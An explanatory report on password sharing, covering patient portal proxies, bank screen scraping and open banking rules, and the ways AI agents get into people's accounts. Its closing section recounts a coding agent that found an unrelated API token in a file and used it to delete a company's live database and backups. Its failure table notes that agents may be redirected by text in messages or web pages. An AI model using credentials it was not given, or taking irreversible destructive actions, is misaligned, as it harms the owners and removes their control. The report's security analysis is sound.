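For *Solutions for Increased Adoption of Patient Portal Shared Access*, Scerpella, Salmi and colleagues (2025) discussed the problem with 47 people, including patients, care partners and hospital managers. The care partners wanted a more convincing reason not to use the patient's login. They suggested an arrangement like Netflix's, with one main account and a sub-account for each person. One theme the researchers identified was that registration has to be easier than sharing a password, which is a hard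 standard to meet, as Ruth's phone call to Daniel showed. The project's members expected changes to the portal software to have the greatest effect, but they had no budget for them and produced an instructional video instead.

### Trust, marriage and emergencies

Convenience explains why people prefer sharing a password to filling out a form, but who receives it depends largely on trust and closeness. *Insights Into Older Adult Patient Concerns Around the Caregiver Proxy Portal Use* (Latulipe, Quandt and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with ten patients aged 60 to 71. All had chronic illnesses and attended a clinic that mainly served people on low incomes or without insurance. Four had given a caregiver access to their portal, all by sharing the password, although the hospital offered proxy accounts.

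They were selective about who got access. One man let his sister, who lived in another state, follow his appointments during cancer treatment. He had not given access to the neighbour who took him to hospital in emergencies, and he worried that she, who didn't drink, would see from his record that he did. Another man's brother could log in, but his home health assistant could not, even though he called the two of them good friends.

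Eight of the ten had also signed a legal form that let the hospital discuss their health with a caregiver but did not give the caregiver a login. They were evidently willing to give formal permission.

A second login can seem pointless to spouses. One patient in the clinics' programme would have offered access only to their wife, but said "I just share my login credentials with her." One couple registered for each other and soon cancelled, after one of them mistook their own record for the other's. But some couples liked being able to open each other's records from their own accounts, and spouses made up about half of the care partners registered by patients in the survey.

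In an emergency, people use whatever access they can set up quickly. Liz Salmi, lead author on the 2024 paper, had two weeks to prepare for her third brain operation and wanted to register her husband as her proxy. The hospital was two hours away and required an ink signature. After hours of calls and emails, she set the portal to send her alerts to his email address so that he would be notified of every test result and note. She meant this to be temporary, but the operation left her struggling with numbers and dates, and they kept the arrangement.

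Some people want a helper to have access only in an emergency. One man in the 2018 interviews had not told his caregiver he had HIV, but he would accept her finding out if she needed the record to help him. Latulipe and colleagues suggest a "break-glass" feature. The patient would choose in advance who could open the record in an emergency, and the portal would log the access and alert the patient. A shared password, by contrast, lets the caregiver open the record at any time.

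### Older adults and their banks

Older people share banking passwords for similar reasons, often without a formal alternative. In *Unofficial Proxies*, Latulipe, Dsouza and Cumbers (2022) studied people in Canada who help an older relative or friend with banking, and found that those who helped online often knew the older person's login. Many of the helpers who banked online were older adults themselves, so the practice isn't limited to children helping parents. *Beyond the 'Unofficial Proxy'* (2025) found the same practice in the UK, where widespread branch closures have made it harder to avoid online banking.

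Latulipe and Havens (2024), in *Password sharing is common for older adults*, blame banks for offering no better way to let a caregiver help. But they draw on a survey of only 42 people, and some American banks do offer helper accounts, as Ruth's example showed. An account holder can also make the helper a joint owner, but that gives the helper far more than the ability to pay bills.

For *Proxy Accounts & Behavioural Nudges* (2024), researchers built a realistic prototype of a different design, a bank proxy account with prompts intended to keep the helper honest, and had 21 people think aloud as they used it. Such a test can show whether people understand a design, but not whether families would use it instead of sharing a password. Experience with patient portals suggests that many would not.

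### What a separate login fixes

When a relative writes from the patient's login, the doctor may not know who is asking. Wolff and colleagues report that in the messages Pecina and colleagues read, helpers who used the patient's login identified themselves only about half the time. When they don't, the doctor may be unable to tell whether the patient wants a new prescription, or has even agreed to the relative's involvement.

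The same doubt applies to health questionnaires and to legal documents such as advance directives, which state the treatment a person wants if they become unable to decide. Wolff and colleagues add that doctors may write less frankly when they don't know who will read their notes. The portal studies describe these risks but don't count the medical mistakes that result.

Researchers are developing software to spot messages that the patient didn't write, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. No one has to guess who wrote a message if the helper uses a proxy account.

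A proxy account also keeps the helper out of other accounts where the patient uses the same password. The 2018 interview study warns that these could include email or a bank account. One woman in that study chose an easy-to-remember portal password and shared it with her daughter. Such a password may also be easier for a stranger to guess.

Ending access is also simpler with a proxy account, because the patient does not have to change a password, which some patients could not do on their own. One care partner in the clinics' programme had created a portal account for a patient with dementia who had no computer or smartphone, and logged in as that patient. In practice, the helper controls such an account and the patient cannot take back control.

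### What a separate login leaves unsolved

A proxy account still exposes private information if it shows the helper the whole record. Most of the ten patients in the 2018 study didn't know that their portal contained bills. One woman would have trusted her best friend to make appointments and renew prescriptions, but not to see the bills, because "my finances are my business". At that hospital, either her password or a proxy account would have given her friend access to the bills too. In the clinics' programme, several patients refused to register anyone for privacy reasons, including one who didn't want their children to see everything.

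Limits on a proxy account don't protect the patient if the helper logs in as the patient. Some US states let teenagers get certain kinds of care, such as sexual health services, without their parents' knowledge, and a hospital can design a parent's account to keep that care private. *The 21st Century Cures Act and Multiuser Electronic Health Record Access* cites an estimate that parents or guardians may use as many as 76% of teenagers' portal accounts. Families had set up proxy accounts for only 0.3% to 10% of teenagers who had their own portal accounts.

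A separate login also does little to stop a controlling relative. Staff in the clinics' programme thought it might curb abuse by someone who logs in as the patient, but recognised that an abuser could continue under their own login. One physician described a patient who had given her sister shared access. The sister came to dominate the exchanges and the patient withdrew, so the clinic began putting off the sister's questions until the next visit. The patient could have removed her sister's access at any time, but she may not have felt free to.

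Doctors interviewed for *An Untapped Potential in Primary Care* (Casillas, Cemballi and colleagues, 2020) said that they look for such pressure in person by speaking to the patient and the caregiver separately, examining the patient for signs of abuse and watching their body language. They doubted that they could do the same through a portal. With a proxy account, the doctor can see who is writing, but not whether the patient agreed freely.

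Latulipe and colleagues expect some patients to keep sharing passwords however easy proxy accounts become. They suggest that the portal ask each person at login whether they are the patient or a caregiver, and record the answer. If a caregiver logs in, the portal could also send the patient a message about setting up a proxy account. This would help doctors and families who are willing to be open about who is using the account, but a relative who wanted to hide could choose "patient".

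## How did financial apps move away from asking for bank passwords?

Financial apps began moving away from bank passwords once banks offered them another way to get customers' data. Regulators in the United Kingdom and the European Union ordered banks to provide this access. In the United States, large banks have mostly arranged it by contract, while a federal rule that would have required it is on hold. Some apps still log in with their customers' passwords. These apps are the closest precedent for AI agents, because both are software that logs in as the account owner.

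### How screen scraping works

Suppose Ruth has accounts at three banks and wants a budgeting app to show them together. The app asks for her username and password for each bank. It usually passes them to a data aggregator, a company such as Plaid that maintains connections to many banks and sells apps access to them. The aggregator stores each password in a recoverable form because its software will have to enter it again. The software logs in to each bank's website as Ruth, copies her balances and payments from the pages, and returns regularly to update them. The industry calls this screen scraping.

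Scraping has the same faults as Daniel's use of Ruth's password, including that the app gets full access to the account and Ruth can't remove one app without disconnecting the rest. Scraping is also unreliable, because it can fail when the bank redesigns a web page, and a request for a one-time code can stop it until Ruth responds.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, named two further risks when it issued its final rule on data access, *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024): copies of customers' credentials spread among companies, and those companies collect more data than they need.

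Customers accepted these risks largely because scraping worked with almost any bank and the alternative was to copy the figures by hand. Scraping also looked respectable, because Citibank had its own portal for viewing accounts from several companies by 2000, and in 2001 a US banking regulator issued guidance for banks offering such services. Apps later used the same access to check a borrower's income, confirm a customer's identity or set up payments.

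The CFPB estimates that at least 100 million Americans had given an outside company access to their accounts by 2022, through scraping or other means. Companies accessed or tried to access those accounts between 50 billion and 100 billion times that year. For 100 million people, that averages 500 to 1,000 attempts per person, so software must have made most of them without the customer present.

### The same habit on the early web

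Websites outside finance also asked users for passwords to other services in the mid-2000s. Social networks asked new members for their email passwords to search their address books for friends, and small apps built around Twitter asked for Twitter passwords. Google, Yahoo and Flickr each created their own replacement for the password, but developers had to support each one separately.

In late 2006, Twitter engineer Blaine Cook and several others looked for an open standard for giving apps access to users' accounts and found none. Their group published the first version of OAuth in December 2007. It gave apps a common way to obtain a limited access token instead of the user's password.

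Twitter stopped accepting passwords from apps in August 2010, and apps that had not adopted OAuth lost their connection. Twitter could force the change because it ran the only service involved and had already built the replacement. Banking had thousands of separate services, and most had no replacement to offer.

### Orders from regulators in Britain and Europe

In 2017 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered the nine largest providers of current accounts to give outside apps access through interfaces built to a common standard. The system opened in January 2018. Customers now approve an app through their bank instead of giving it their password. The regulator's main aim was to increase competition, and better password security was a by-product. It acted because customers rarely changed banks and new firms could not offer them much without their data.

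Since January 2018, the EU's second Payment Services Directive has let licensed firms read a customer's payment account or start a payment from it with the customer's consent, and banks can't require these firms to sign a contract first. Technical standards that took effect in September 2019 also require the firms to identify themselves to the bank, so their software can no longer pose as the customer.

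Those standards still allowed access through the customer's website. A bank could either build a dedicated interface or let identified firms use the website. If a dedicated interface failed to answer five requests in a row within 30 seconds, firms could go back to the website until the interface recovered, unless the national regulator had exempted the bank. Under EU law, firms could therefore still scrape the customer's pages, but they could no longer impersonate the customer, because the bank could see which firm was in the account.

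Repeated consent caused more trouble for customers. The EU standards originally required them to prove their identity to each bank again every 90 days, or the app would lose access. The UK changed its rules in 2022 so that customers could reconfirm their consent in the app instead, and the EU extended the interval to 180 days in 2023. A short interval ends access that people have forgotten about, but it also disconnects apps they still use.

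Both systems are due for replacement. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create a longer-term scheme, and EU negotiators provisionally agreed on new payment rules in November 2025.

Open Banking Ltd, the body that runs the British standard, reported 10 million users in July 2024, according to the CFPB. That is about one UK resident in seven. The American estimate for 2022 is about three in ten, though it counts people who had ever authorised access, which is not quite the same as counting users. Even so, the United States, which had no working rule, probably had a larger share of people sharing their bank data, because apps could scrape it without waiting for the banks. The number of people who use such apps is therefore a poor measure of how many have stopped sharing passwords.

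### The American rule

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial regulation law, gives Americans a right to their own financial data in electronic form, subject to rules that the CFPB writes. The agency began gathering evidence in 2016, according to its rulemaking timeline, and finished the rule in October 2024.

Nearly everyone who advised the CFPB agreed that something safer should replace scraping. Voluntary change was slow because each bank had to choose to build an interface and then agree on terms with the companies that would use it. Banks and apps also had conflicting interests, since a bank could protect its business by withholding data from competitors and apps could gain by collecting more than their customers' requests required. The few aggregators that handled most of the traffic profited from the lack of a common standard because apps depended on their private connections.

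The 2024 rule required banks to provide a free interface that answered a minimum share of requests. An app had to obtain the customer's signed consent and collect only the data reasonably necessary for the service the customer had asked for. It could not count advertising or selling the data as part of that service. Consent lasted a year at most, and the customer could withdraw it sooner. Banks with less than $850 million in assets were exempt. Of the rest, the largest had to comply by April 2026 and the smallest by 2030.

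Law360's *Unpacking the CFPB's Personal Financial Data Final Rule* points out that the rule did not ban scraping, although a bank could not meet its duty under the rule by allowing it. An app could keep using the customer's password where no interface existed.

Banking groups sued the day the CFPB finalised the rule. A spokesperson for JPMorgan Chase told Banking Dive that the rule would mean "open season for more fraud and scams". The table is based on two accounts of what followed, the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025) and *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026), a guide from Bloom Credit, which sells data-sharing software.

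| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | The CFPB, under new leadership, calls its own rule unlawful and asks the court to set it aside |
| July 2025 | The CFPB says that it will rewrite the rule instead |
| 29 October 2025 | A federal court in Kentucky suspends the deadlines and bars the CFPB from enforcing the rule |
| 30 March 2026 | An appeals court pauses the case until the CFPB finishes the new version |
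| 1 April 2026 | The original deadline for the largest banks passes without effect |
| 6 August 2026 | The CFPB sends a proposed new rule to the White House for review |
| October 2026 | The review continues, and the proposal remains unpublished |

Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Likely to Take Quicker Route in Revising Open Banking Rule* reports that the judge thought the banks were likely to win, but the 2024 rule has not been repealed. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026), an overview on a legal blog, the order binds only the CFPB, so state officials might argue that they can still enforce the rule. New York legislators have also introduced bills that would create a similar right under state law, extend it to small businesses and ban fees.

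### Change by contract, and its limits

Large American banks have continued to replace passwords even though no enforceable rule requires it. American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* (2026) reports that Truist agreed with Plaid in March 2026 to move its customers to access tokens. JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo, Citi and many others have similar agreements. It's unclear whether the market would have managed without regulation. The Congressional Research Service notes that some firms built their services because they expected a rule, wanted to meet customer demand, or both.

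It is uncertain how much password-based access remains. The CFPB described scraping as "still common but risky" in October 2024, and Consumer Finance Monitor called it "prevalent" in June 2026, but neither gave a percentage. Password-based access is probably more common among customers of small banks, since interfaces are most widespread at large ones. This is partly because building and maintaining an interface costs a small bank more relative to its size.

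Even when a bank offers an interface, an aggregator may refuse to use it. In late 2025, Wells Fargo and PNC told the aggregator Trustly to stop scraping and connect through Akoya, a network that supplies their interfaces. Months later, Trustly was still scraping Wells Fargo's customer data, according to American Banker. Akoya has asked the CFPB to ban scraping, arguing that without a ban, banks pay for a safe system while their customers remain exposed to the unsafe one. The argument is reasonable, but Akoya would also gain business from a ban.

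Some members of Congress want to keep the password as an option. Their bill, the GUARD Financial Data Act, would require aggregators to explain the risks of scraping and let customers opt out. Banks could not block scraping for customers who did not opt out. Passwords appeal to apps because they work without the bank's approval. An interface protects the customer better, but the bank can withhold data from it, let it run badly or charge for it.

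### Who pays for the interface

JPMorgan Chase told aggregators in 2025 that it would charge for access to customers' data, and Plaid agreed to pay that September. The companies did not publish the price. The bank complained that many requests came from apps relying on a permission given once, when the customer opened an account, rather than from customers themselves. The CFPB's figure of hundreds of attempts per person fits that complaint, although an app that warns about overdrafts has good reason to check a balance every day.

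Banks argue that interfaces are expensive to build and secure, and that companies in other industries pay for similar connections. Financial technology firms reply that the law gives customers a right to their data, and that fees would let banks make competing services more expensive. The Congressional Research Service notes that JPMorgan reportedly planned its highest fees for payment companies, whose services can draw customers away from the cards that earn banks money. Todd Zywicki, a law professor who once led a CFPB task force, told The Center Square that banks must already give customers this information free, so sending it to an app should add little cost. He expects apps to pass any fee on to their customers.

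The CFPB reportedly plans a compromise in which banks would answer a certain number of data requests free and could charge for the rest. Nine trade groups, representing shops, financial technology firms and cryptocurrency firms, oppose the fees and the limit on free requests, according to the American Fintech Council's *Fintech, Digital Asset, and Merchant Groups Urge CFPB* (2026). High fees could slow the move away from passwords, because an app that uses a customer's password to scrape data pays the bank nothing.

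### Why customers stopped handing over passwords

The order of events suggests that warnings did little to move apps away from passwords. Regulators and banks criticised scraping for years while the number of people using it grew. Apps stopped asking for passwords where a bank had opened an interface and the aggregator had agreed to use it. When Truist and Plaid make their change, the app sends Truist's customers to the bank to log in, so they don't have to weigh the risks of sharing a password. This explanation is an inference from what companies and regulators did, since none of them reported asking customers for their reasons.

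The new method also takes almost no extra effort for the customer. Ruth still enters her bank password, but on the bank's screen instead of the app's. Patients and helpers have to set up a proxy account themselves, whereas banks and aggregators did the setup for their customers. This may explain why access tokens spread among financial apps while few patients registered a helper.

### Reading an account and acting in it

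Passwords are harder to replace for AI agents than for budgeting apps, which mostly need to read data. Balances and transactions look much alike at every bank, so the industry can agree on a standard list of data to share. An agent may need to cancel a subscription, dispute a charge or change an address, and each service would have to define a separate permission for each action. An agent's mistakes are also more serious, because it may pay the wrong amount if it misreads a bill, while a budgeting app that misreads a balance shows the wrong number.

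European law lets licensed firms take one kind of action, starting payments, but the customer normally has to approve each payment with the bank. This protects the customer's money but makes delegating the task somewhat less convenient. The American rule covered only data, including the details a company needs to set up a payment, and left liability for fraud to existing law.

The financial industry could also change millions of connections through a small number of contracts, because most of the traffic passed through a few aggregators. A personal agent may visit any shop, airline or government office, many of which have no interface for agents or don't want them to visit.

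American law has not settled whom a bank must accept as a customer's representative. Section 1033 extends the right to data to a consumer's "agents, trustees, or representatives", as Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* (2025) notes, and Congress wrote those words in 2010 with people and companies in mind. In *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025), the CFPB reopened the question of who qualifies. Its answer could determine whether a company that runs an AI agent can demand a user's bank data. Even under a broad definition, the agent could see Ruth's electricity bill payments but would not gain the right to make one.

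## How do AI agents get into people's accounts today?

AI agents get into people's accounts in five main ways: a password typed into the chat, a browser where the user has already logged in, the user's own account on a computer, a long-lived key stored in a file, and a connector that uses an access token. With the first three, the service usually can't tell the agent from the account owner. Identity specialists report that people often give their own credentials to agents, but there appears to be no survey of how many people do this.

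### What identity specialists report

In NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write that giving agents personal and work credentials "has quickly become a common pattern". They blame the rush to get agents working, and warn that the practice makes it hard to establish who was responsible for a payment or a disclosure of health information. They draw on public comments and conversations with people who build and use agents, but give no figures.

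A group within the OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains identity standards, had made the same complaint in March. The foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) describes credential sharing as the most pressing security threat to agent systems. Members of the group reported that private equity firms had AI assistants use partners' credentials to log in to email and SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, and examine companies involved in mergers and acquisitions. They also reported that insurance companies had agents decide claims while logged in as human claims adjusters. In both cases, the agent's actions were recorded as the human's.

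These reports are good evidence that the practice has reached regulated industries, but they don't include firm names or case counts. The group's members include security vendors, and the foundation publishes some of the standards it recommends. NIST also consulted the identity industry for its post, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

### A password in the chat

Suppose Ruth wants an agent to pay her electricity bill. She could type her bank password into the conversation and ask the agent to log in. The model would then receive the password as text, and a copy might remain in the saved conversation.

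Agent companies generally warn users against pasting passwords into the chat. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, which covers a browser that ChatGPT operates on a remote computer, tells users never to paste passwords or security codes into the conversation. When the agent reaches a login page, it pauses and shows the user a separate form. OpenAI says that the password goes straight from this form to the remote browser, that the model can't see it and that ChatGPT doesn't store it. As recently as July 2026, OpenAI said on the same page that the cloud browser could not sign in to websites at all. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* dates the change to 25 August.

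OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, has relaxed its advice on sharing credentials. In June 2026, OpenClaw told users on its *Browser login* page, "Do not give the model your credentials." By November, it allowed the agent to enter the owner's credentials in a login form for a task the owner had authorised, though it still recommended logging in by hand and asked users to keep credentials out of the chat. In *Secrets, storage, and logs*, OpenClaw warns that saved transcripts can include pasted secrets despite automatic redaction.

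### A browser that is already logged in

Ruth could instead log in to her bank herself and let the agent take over the browser. The agent then works within her session and doesn't need her password. This resembles the cookie sharing that the Cambridge researchers proposed, except that the agent may receive all her sessions at once. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes a feature that lets the Gemini model do tasks in the user's browser. Gemini can use every site where the user is signed in, which for Ruth might include her email and patient portal as well as her bank.

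Google also restricts the agent to sites relevant to the task, asks the user to confirm before the agent opens sites with highly sensitive financial or health data, and may have the user complete a payment personally. Google's software enforces these limits. The bank does not know about them and would accept any request that got past them.

A separate browser exposes less than the user's own browser. ChatGPT's cloud browser starts without any of the user's sessions, so Ruth could sign in to her bank and nothing else. She would stay signed in for later tasks until the session expired or she cleared it. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the desktop app's built-in browser also keeps its own sessions, but users can choose a Chrome extension that gives the agent their existing cookies and logins.

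Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a separate browser profile with no access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, so it can see a bank balance without seeing the password. Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome to manage financial accounts, and by that advice Ruth should pay the bill herself. Both Anthropic and Google hold the user responsible for what the agent does.

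Ruth can usually cut off this kind of access without changing her password. ChatGPT users can clear the cloud browser's data for one site, and Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* explains how to revoke permission site by site. Google Password Manager can fill in a login for Gemini without showing it to the model, and users can turn this off for a particular site. But Gemini could presumably still use that site if Ruth had logged in herself.

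Websites sometimes detect that software is operating the browser. OpenAI says that some sites block its agent, and it offers instructions for those that want to allow it. Detecting automation doesn't show whether the account owner approved it, so a site may block an approved agent along with a thief's. OpenClaw's developers warn that automated logins can get an account locked. For strict sites such as X, they recommend using the browser on the user's own machine because an isolated browser is more likely to trigger bot detection. Defences against bots may therefore push people towards running agents with less isolation.

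Stronger logins can have a similar effect. A passkey replaces the password with a secret key. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes something similar for agents, notes that agents can't use passkeys directly. When OpenClaw's browser runs without a visible window, it dismisses a site's passkey request so the site can offer a password or one-time code instead.

### The user's own account on a computer

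An agent that runs under a person's own account on their laptop can open whatever that person can open. Fisher and Galluzzo describe this as a common way to set up agents for writing software, documents and presentations, and say that many developers prefer it. *Agent Authenticator* lists what such an agent may find on a developer's machine, including a key for logging in to servers, a token for the code-hosting site GitHub and a saved login for a cloud computing service. The developer doesn't have to share these with the agent, because they are already on the machine.

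The OpenID Foundation's group points out that an agent on the user's device may inherit files and work credentials as well as browser sessions.

Microsoft announced in *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) that agents in its Copilot Actions preview would get their own standard account on the PC, so that Windows could set their permissions separately from the user's. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* adds that the agent works in its own Windows session alongside the user's. OpenClaw's developers recommend that companies sharing one agent among staff give it a dedicated computer account and browser profile, with neither signed in to anyone's personal Apple or Google account.

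A separate account of this kind protects the files on Ruth's laptop, but not her bank account if the agent still logs in there with her password.

### A long-lived key in a file

An API key is a string that a program sends to a service to gain access. It often works until somebody cancels it. Fisher and Galluzzo say that giving an agent one is often the fastest way to get a trial running. But the key doesn't prove who is using it, and it usually gives access to everything the service offers to programs. People also leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

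Access tokens can also be long-lived. Members of the OpenID Foundation's group had seen companies store four-month tokens for their agents to use, whereas the group recommends a lifetime of minutes for most tasks. The group also complains that AI companies make keys hard to avoid, because most, including OpenAI and Anthropic, required one for direct access to their models.

In *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026), a study of OpenClaw's security, one user complains that OpenClaw "keeps your logins, bank tokens, and keys in basic text files". OpenClaw's documentation partly supports this. It tells users to assume that anything in the program's folder may contain secrets, and to block other accounts on the computer from reading the folder.

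A key is easier to withdraw if only the agent uses it. If Ruth creates one for the agent alone, she can cancel it without stopping her other programs. If the agent uses a key that those programs also use, cancelling it cuts them off too.

### A connector with an access token

A connector gives an agent an access token for a service, much as a bank's interface gives one to a budgeting app. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, described how users could connect Gmail or GitHub and log in by hand to any other website through the browser. OpenAI now advises users to prefer a connected app when one can do the task.

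Of the five routes, connectors expose the least, but they depend on the service. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that moving to modern tokens does not by itself narrow an agent's access, because many services still define permissions broadly. The token also has to be stored safely. OpenClaw keeps some of its connectors' tokens in a database on the user's computer, where a thief with access to the disk might find them.

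The table compares the routes as people typically use them. The order is approximate because a badly stored key can do more damage than a carefully isolated browser.

| Route | Does the agent see the secret? | How broad is the access? | Can the owner revoke it alone? | Can the service tell agent from owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password in the chat | Yes | The whole account | No, the password has to change | Not reliably |
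| Logged-in browser | Usually not | Every site signed in to in that browser | Often, through the agent's settings | Not reliably |
| User's own computer account | It can read many of those stored there | Everything the user can open | Only if the agent has not copied any credentials | Usually not |
| API key in a file | Often | Usually everything the service offers to programs | Yes, if only the agent uses the key | Only if the key is the agent's own |
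| Connector with access token | Usually not | What the token's scope permits | Yes | Usually, by the connected app |

### How common each route is

Surveys have measured how many people use agents and what people type into chatbots, but not how agents log in. EY's *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical as adoption grows* (2026) reports that 16% of people surveyed in 23 markets had used AI that acts on their behalf in the previous six months. At most, then, roughly 16% of those surveyed could have shared a credential with an agent in that time. EY, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, has an interest in showing that adoption is growing.

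The closest academic figures date from mid-2024, when Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened 3,270 UK adults and surveyed 906 who used chatbots at least weekly. More than 92% of those who used one at work said they never gave it passwords, and the answers for leisure use were similar. Connecting the chatbot to other programs was more common than sharing passwords, as the table shows.

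| Program the chatbot could use | At work (601 people) | In leisure time (763 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Any program | 23.6% | 15.6% |
| Calendar | 8.0% | 6.7% |
| Email | 6.3% | 5.8% |

At work, people were about three times as likely to connect a program as to have ever typed in a password. The comparison may not hold for today's agents. In 2024 most chatbots couldn't log in to a website, so users had little reason to give them a password. Grosse and Ebert acknowledge that people may also under-report behaviour they know is unwise.

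There are no figures for the other routes. Fisher and Galluzzo say that agents commonly run under the user's own account and that keys are commonly left in files, but they base both claims on professional experience.

### Do people share with agents for the same reasons?

No published study appears to have asked people why they give agents their passwords. Any link to the reasons people share passwords with each other is therefore an inference, and it is stronger for some reasons than for others.

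Of the reasons people share credentials with each other, convenience and the lack of an alternative apply best to AI agents. Fisher and Galluzzo expect consumers to keep sharing credentials until the secure method is also the easy one, and care partners said something similar about patient portals. *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026) explored designs for an agent that would manage people's online privacy. Participants liked the idea of less effort, and several implied that they would give the agent broad access so that it could manage "everything". They might be more careful with a real bank account, but if a service has no connector, being careful doesn't give them another way to grant access. Even a bank that offers accounts for helpers may not offer them for software. WESTconsin's procedure, for example, requires the helper to take a verification call.

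Identity teams at companies are also under time pressure. They get days, not months, to arrange access for agents, according to the OpenID Foundation's group, which calls reusing existing keys the "path of least resistance". Employees at the multinational that Bartsch and Sasse studied shared passwords when permission came too slowly. The identity teams are trying to meet a deployment schedule, however, while a hospital doctor may have a patient waiting. No comparable evidence exists about people who use agents at home.

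Workplace norms are harder to judge. Of the characteristics Grosse and Ebert tested, only being allowed to use a chatbot at work predicted whether employees connected it to other programs. That could reflect a norm, or employees with permission may have had more chances to connect something. People in offices share accounts mainly to work together, but that motive probably doesn't apply to agents, because an agent usually takes over a task from one person.

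Trust seems to work differently with agents. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech, all new to this kind of agent, use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks: finding a tuition deadline, emailing a professor, comparing internship offers, planning a schedule and checking an assignment before submission. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

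Participants' trust averaged between 3.80 and 3.95 for four of the tasks but only 3.10 for the email. Their wish to be asked first was 4.65 for the email and below 3 for every other task. OpenClaw had sent the email without showing it to them, and all 20 named this as a risk. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review. Most participants considered the email itself adequate. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which users object to what the agent did on their behalf even when it did it well.

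The students were also wary of using the agent with personal accounts. On average, they rated their agreement that they would hesitate to do so at 3.85 out of 5, and 18 of the 20 considered the agent riskier than an ordinary chatbot. But the study used a test email account and invented documents, and included no questions about passwords. All the students did the tasks in the same order, and their reaction to the email partly reflects the lack of a preview in the version of OpenClaw they used. Less technical users might be more cautious, or might not recognise the risk.

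People who are wary of agents may still use them. Participants in *PrivWeb* (2025), a study of agents that browse the web, worried that the software could extract their passwords during login, yet some had not read the privacy policies, where they might have found out. EY likewise found that security was people's greatest concern while use continued to grow. Trust helps to explain which relatives or neighbours are given a password, but people may give an agent access despite their doubts because the task is tedious and they have no way to grant narrower access.

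A credential also can't enforce the distinctions that the students made. They trusted the same agent to search files but not to send an email without showing them first, whereas an email password allows both reading and sending. People often have to decide what an agent can access before they know what it will do with that access. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts by people describing their own use of OpenClaw. The concerns in these posts clustered more around the conditions users set for a task, such as what the agent could access, what it cost and when it had to ask, than around other parts of the system. Posts about how well the agent did the job described the user's concern as satisfied in 67.7% of cases, compared with 10.7% for posts about exposure to risk. People who post on Reddit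 aren't typical users, and those who write about risk probably do so because something worried them.

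## What goes wrong when an AI agent holds someone's credentials?

An AI agent with someone's credentials can cause the same problems as a person with a borrowed password. The service can't distinguish the agent's actions from the owner's, the agent has more access than the task requires, and the owner can't easily revoke it. Agents also work faster than an owner can react, and they may follow instructions that strangers wrote. They keep copies of passwords in memory and logs, and may use one person's login while working for another. The evidence comes mainly from incidents and from one large experiment on logins kept in shared memory. The incidents show that these failures happen, but not how often.

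| Failure | With a person | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| No attribution | The service records the helper's actions as the owner's | The same |
| Excess access | The helper can open whatever the password opens | The same, and the agent may use other credentials it finds on the computer |
| Hard revocation | A new password shuts out everyone who used the old one | The same, and the agent may finish before the owner acts |
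| Speed | A person works through an account click by click | Software can delete a database or hundreds of emails before anyone steps in |
| Text from strangers | A fraudster has to deceive the helper | A message or web page that the agent reads may redirect it |
| Stored secrets | Sticky notes and spreadsheets | Saved notes, transcripts and logs, which software may feed back to the agent |
| Wrong person | A doctor orders medicine in a record that a colleague left open | An agent that serves several people logs in to the wrong one's account |

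### A token in an unrelated file

PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses, lost its main database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, describes the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway.

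The agent needed a credential to do that, and found an API token in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single command that, within nine seconds, deleted the live database and the backups stored with it.

Railway's safeguard against this kind of accident did not cover its API, the route that programs use. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account, that a customer who deleted a volume on the company's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the API deleted it at once. It treated the agent's request like any other with a valid token. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

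The two companies, each with a reason to blame the other, disagree about whether Railway let users limit a token's access. Crane writes that it didn't, and that it gave no warning of how much a token allowed. Abdelwahab lists three kinds of token with narrower access, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. In either version, Crane had stored a token with access to the whole account without knowing it.

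The next morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. He published his account about 30 hours after the deletion. Railway later recovered all the data, so the permanent loss was smaller than his account suggests.

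A human contractor with the same token could have deleted the same volume. But Crane never gave the agent this token, and a contractor would probably have asked for one before searching unrelated files. Abdelwahab adds that people can tell a live system from a test copy and tend to stop and ask for help after a mistake, while agents tend to carry on, though this is a hosting company's impression rather than a measurement.

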